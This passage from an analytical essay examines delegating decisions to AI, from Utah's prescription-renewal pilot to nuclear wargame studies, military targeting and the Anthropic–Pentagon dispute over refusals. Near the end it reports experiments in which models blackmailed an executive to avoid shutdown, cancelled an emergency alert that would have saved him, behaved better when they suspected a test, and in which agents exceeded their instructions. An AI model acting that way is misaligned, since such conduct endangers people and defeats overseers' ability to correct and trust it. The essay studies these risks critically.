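Utah is testing a narrower form of delegation. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a brief from Stanford University.

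Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The system passed the other cases to a physician. At launch, Doctronic had told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time.

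Physicians disagreed with 9 per cent of the 72 recommendations made per 100 requests, or about six or seven. Those disagreements did no harm because, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains, a physician checks every recommendation in the first phase. If a later phase drops that check, about the same number of renewals would go ahead that a physician would have objected to. Some of those objections may concern paperwork and others a dangerous drug, but the published figures do not separate them.

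The results also lack a human baseline, and two physicians would not agree on every renewal. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a necessary medicine. The sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. In April, the state's medical licensing board found the risk too great and demanded an immediate shutdown, according to Medical Economics (2026), but officials kept the pilot running.

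Letting software approve requests alone and sending the rest to a clinician protects patients in the Medicare programme better than patients in Utah, because the dangerous mistake in the Medicare programme is a refusal, while in Utah it is an approval. Utah's system can also make mistakes because it lacks information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the health records that a patient's regular doctor keeps. If those records include a kidney test that the patient has forgotten, a better model without access to them will still approve the wrong dose.

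### Whether better models have widened delegation

People who expect more capable AI to increase harm predict that institutions will hand over more decisions as models improve. The Utah pilot fits this prediction best, because the state let an AI system do work that state law had reserved for licensed professionals. But this is only one pilot, and the fact that it began after models improved doesn't show that the improvement caused it.

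Other cases suggest that institutions delegate many decisions without waiting for capable systems. Robodebt multiplied the number of checks about fortyfold using arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used hiring algorithms from a single supplier, HireVue. Most of today's language models did not exist then. CMS was considering more urgent treatments before it had any results from the simpler ones. In all three cases, low cost or the hope of savings explains the expansion at least as well as the software's quality does.

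Nobody appears to have tested the prediction directly. An agency could test it by recording, before and after each change of model, the share of cases that no person examined and how serious those cases were. Without such records, a rise in delegation is easy to miss, particularly if a person still signs every decision but spends less time on each.

Some handovers have brought measured benefits. In Sweden, a trial led by Kristina Lång randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software rated the risk in each image, and most low-risk images then went to only one radiologist. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm,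 but follow-up found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

The Swedish hospitals let software choose how many people should look at each image, but a radiologist still read every one. The software was specialised, so the gain did not depend on general capability. People also made the final decisions in the studies of AI interviews in the Philippines and clinical checks in Nairobi. All three studies had a comparison group. There is much less evidence for letting a system decide alone, but Medicare's pilot could add to it. CMS chose the six states partly because they allow comparisons, so researchers could later check whether patients there fared worse than similar patients elsewhere.

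## Decisions on the use of force and the worst outcomes

In decisions about the use of force, the average error rate matters less than how bad the worst errors are and how often they happen. An order to fire can kill hundreds of people within minutes, with no chance to appeal, whereas a wrongly refused treatment usually harms one patient and there is often time to correct it.

Suppose an air-defence crew decides 1,000 times a year whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. With its old system, the crew makes 20 mistakes a year, each killing one person. With a new system, the crew makes four mistakes a year, but on average one in 40 of them brings down an airliner carrying 300 people.

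| Over ten years | Mistakes | Deaths from ordinary mistakes | Deaths on an airliner | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| New system | 40 | 39 | 300 | 339 |

With the new system, the crew makes a fifth as many mistakes and fewer people die in most years, but more people die over the decade. A two-year trial would probably not reveal the problem, because there is an 82 per cent chance that no airliner would be hit in that time. If only one mistake in 80 hit an airliner, the expected total would be about 190 deaths and the new system would be slightly safer on average. A government might still reject it, because shooting down an airliner could start a war.

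### Simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Language models could still influence those decisions by preparing the assessments and options that leaders see. Researchers have therefore studied how models behave in invented crises.

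*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of five language models in simulations of international relations. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The instructions described the actions as having real consequences and did not mention a simulation. None of the models showed a statistically significant fall in aggression over time. The table shows how often they chose the most severe actions in a scenario that began without a conflict.

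| Model | Violent but not nuclear (share of actions) | Nuclear (share of actions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4 was less violent than the weaker GPT-3.5, but this was probably due more to its training to follow instructions and avoid harm than to its general ability. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, was by far the most violent model.

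GPT-4 chose no nuclear action in 30 simulations across three scenarios, but this is also limited evidence of safety. The result is compatible with a nuclear attack in up to about 10 per cent of such simulations, by the same calculation used to estimate the highest plausible error rate after a test without errors.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

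Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, were fired in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis reached threats of strategic strikes, which target an enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into full war the other two times.

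GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. An army that tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. There were few games, though, and Payne notes that those with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Jensen and colleagues used short questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis, and eight models answered each version five times. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers on escalation recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them, mostly the former. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent). At that rate,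 a government that asked it 50 such questions would have about a 62 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

The answers were also unstable. Across five runs of the same question, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A general who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model would give consistently.

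### Why a game is not a command post

The countries in Payne's games are fictional, and each side is trying to win. The models in Jensen and colleagues' test had to choose from a fixed list. Presenting a decision as a game may also make models less restrained. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game.

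This is a reason not to treat the simulated rates as forecasts, but refusals may offer less protection in a real headquarters. Military planners often run exercises that look like games, and Anthropic has said that the versions of Claude it built for national security customers refuse less often when they handle classified information.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to treat contests between models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study how people make decisions. They also think it unsurprising that models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve but contains little about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

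Their objection limits what we can learn from the games about human crises, but it does not make models safer advisers. A model that has learned from one-sided writing may give one-sided advice to a real president. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, more writing about restraint might help, but greater capability alone might only make the model better at arguing for escalation.

To judge AI fairly, we also need to compare it with human decision-makers. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Human leaders have gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. If every year carried the same independent risk, that record would be compatible with a risk of up to about 4 per cent a year. We therefore can't be sure that human leaders are safe either, and Payne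 raises the possibility that the world has been lucky.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over the company's refusal to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops without oversight and safeguards that do not yet exist. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted. His objection could therefore disappear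 if models became reliable enough and the safeguards were built.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered in a post that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose (Nguyen, 2026, *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The evening before, department spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management. If his statement was accurate, the two sides largely agreed about present practice but disagreed about whether a supplier could set the limit. The wording matters because the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

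The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows it to bar the company's products from its contracts. In court, the department argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

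In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding the department's concern reasonable. A California court had ruled for Anthropic in August on a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

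The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions in Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

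Both sides say that Claude is unreliable, but they fear different errors. Anthropic worries about an attack on the wrong people, and the department worries about a refusal when troops need help. Making a model quicker to comply would reduce mistaken refusals but increase mistaken attacks, unless the model also became better at telling the two situations apart, which greater capability could help with. However, neither side has stated how often either error occurs, and the court did not have to decide whether Claude could identify a target correctly.

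Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that present safeguards would hold up in complex military operations. She says people can easily compromise them, intentionally or by accident, even in harmless settings. In war, an enemy would also have a strong reason to look for ways to mislead the system.

### Whether better targeting would spare civilians

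Supporters of more capable AI in war argue that human soldiers set a low standard of safety. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine could behave more humanely than soldiers because it need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or revenge. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

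Some of the worst mistakes have come from misread information. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. A system that pointed out that the airliner was climbing, or that a child was at the site, might have prevented those deaths.

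These cases show what better perception could prevent, but not that the systems armies use have prevented it. According to figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that Bloomberg reported in 2024, people correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. The targeting software Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in snow. Newer software is probably better, but an army would need to repeat the comparison in the conditions where it plans to fight.

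Military officials have confirmed that AI helps choose targets. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, and that people checked its suggestions. Israel's military has confirmed it uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly. In March 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sift information in the war with Iran, and said people made the final decisions about what to shoot. None of these accounts compares civilian deaths with and without AI.

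The clearest documented benefit is speed. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Faster targeting can shorten a war, but it also makes more strikes possible, which could cancel out any drop in civilian deaths per strike.

Even with more accurate software, commanders must still decide how many civilian deaths a target justifies. Unequal weighting of lives by country, as found in GPT-4o, would be especially dangerous in a system that helped them decide.

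An army could get some of the benefit by letting the software stop or delay a strike but never start one. The software's mistakes then could not add attacks on civilians, though a wrongly delayed strike might get soldiers killed. Crews might also become careless, as reviewers do in other fields, if they expected the software to notice every child.

### Whether dependable aims keep pace

A system that identifies every target correctly is still dangerous if it pursues something its commander does not want. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known version, the model read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so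 in 80 per cent.

In another version, the executive was trapped in a computer room with too little oxygen and a dangerous temperature. An automatic alert would have called the emergency services, but the model could cancel it. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, which would have left him to die. They did this when the executive planned to replace them and his plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions.

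The researchers called this second scenario extremely contrived. They had given the model unusual power over emergency calls and left it few good ways to pursue its goal. They said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that the models could choose a person's death to reach a goal, but it gives no estimate of how often a working system would do so.

Suspecting a test may also have affected how the models behaved. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably being tested. This difference makes it less likely that the model was playing along with a story, and supports the concern that systems may behave well only when they recognise a test.

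More capable models did not always blackmail more often. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, blackmailed in 9 per cent of runs of an adapted version of the test, and the smaller o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had used blackmail in the test. Several of those models are much more capable than Claude Opus 4, so capability and behaviour on this test have improved together.

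That improvement may not extend to unfamiliar situations. Developers have known about the scenario since 2025 and can train against the behaviour. The 2026 result also concerns blackmail, not the trapped executive. Anthropic's researchers found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity linked to recognising a test made it misbehave somewhat more. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which capable agents exceeded their instructions and broke into computer systems outside their tests.

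### What carries over to ordinary decisions

We can infer almost nothing from the rates in these experiments about how often a triage system will harm a patient or a lender's software will refuse a good borrower. As with flawed goals, the concern is greater for agents that can take many actions without approval.

Suppose a benefits agency with 400,000 claimants lets an AI agent stop payments, and a fault makes it treat every claimant as a fraudster. Without a limit, all of them could lose their income in one night. If the software blocks further action after 500 stopped payments until a person has checked a sample, at most 500 people lose their payments before that check. The limit works even if nobody can predict the fault or explain the agent's aims.

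Deadlines could also affect how AI systems make decisions in an ordinary office. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained until it faced losing by a set deadline, and hiring models became more biased when researchers added realistic details about the employer. A hospital or benefits office should therefore test a system with the targets, backlogs and time limits it will face in use.
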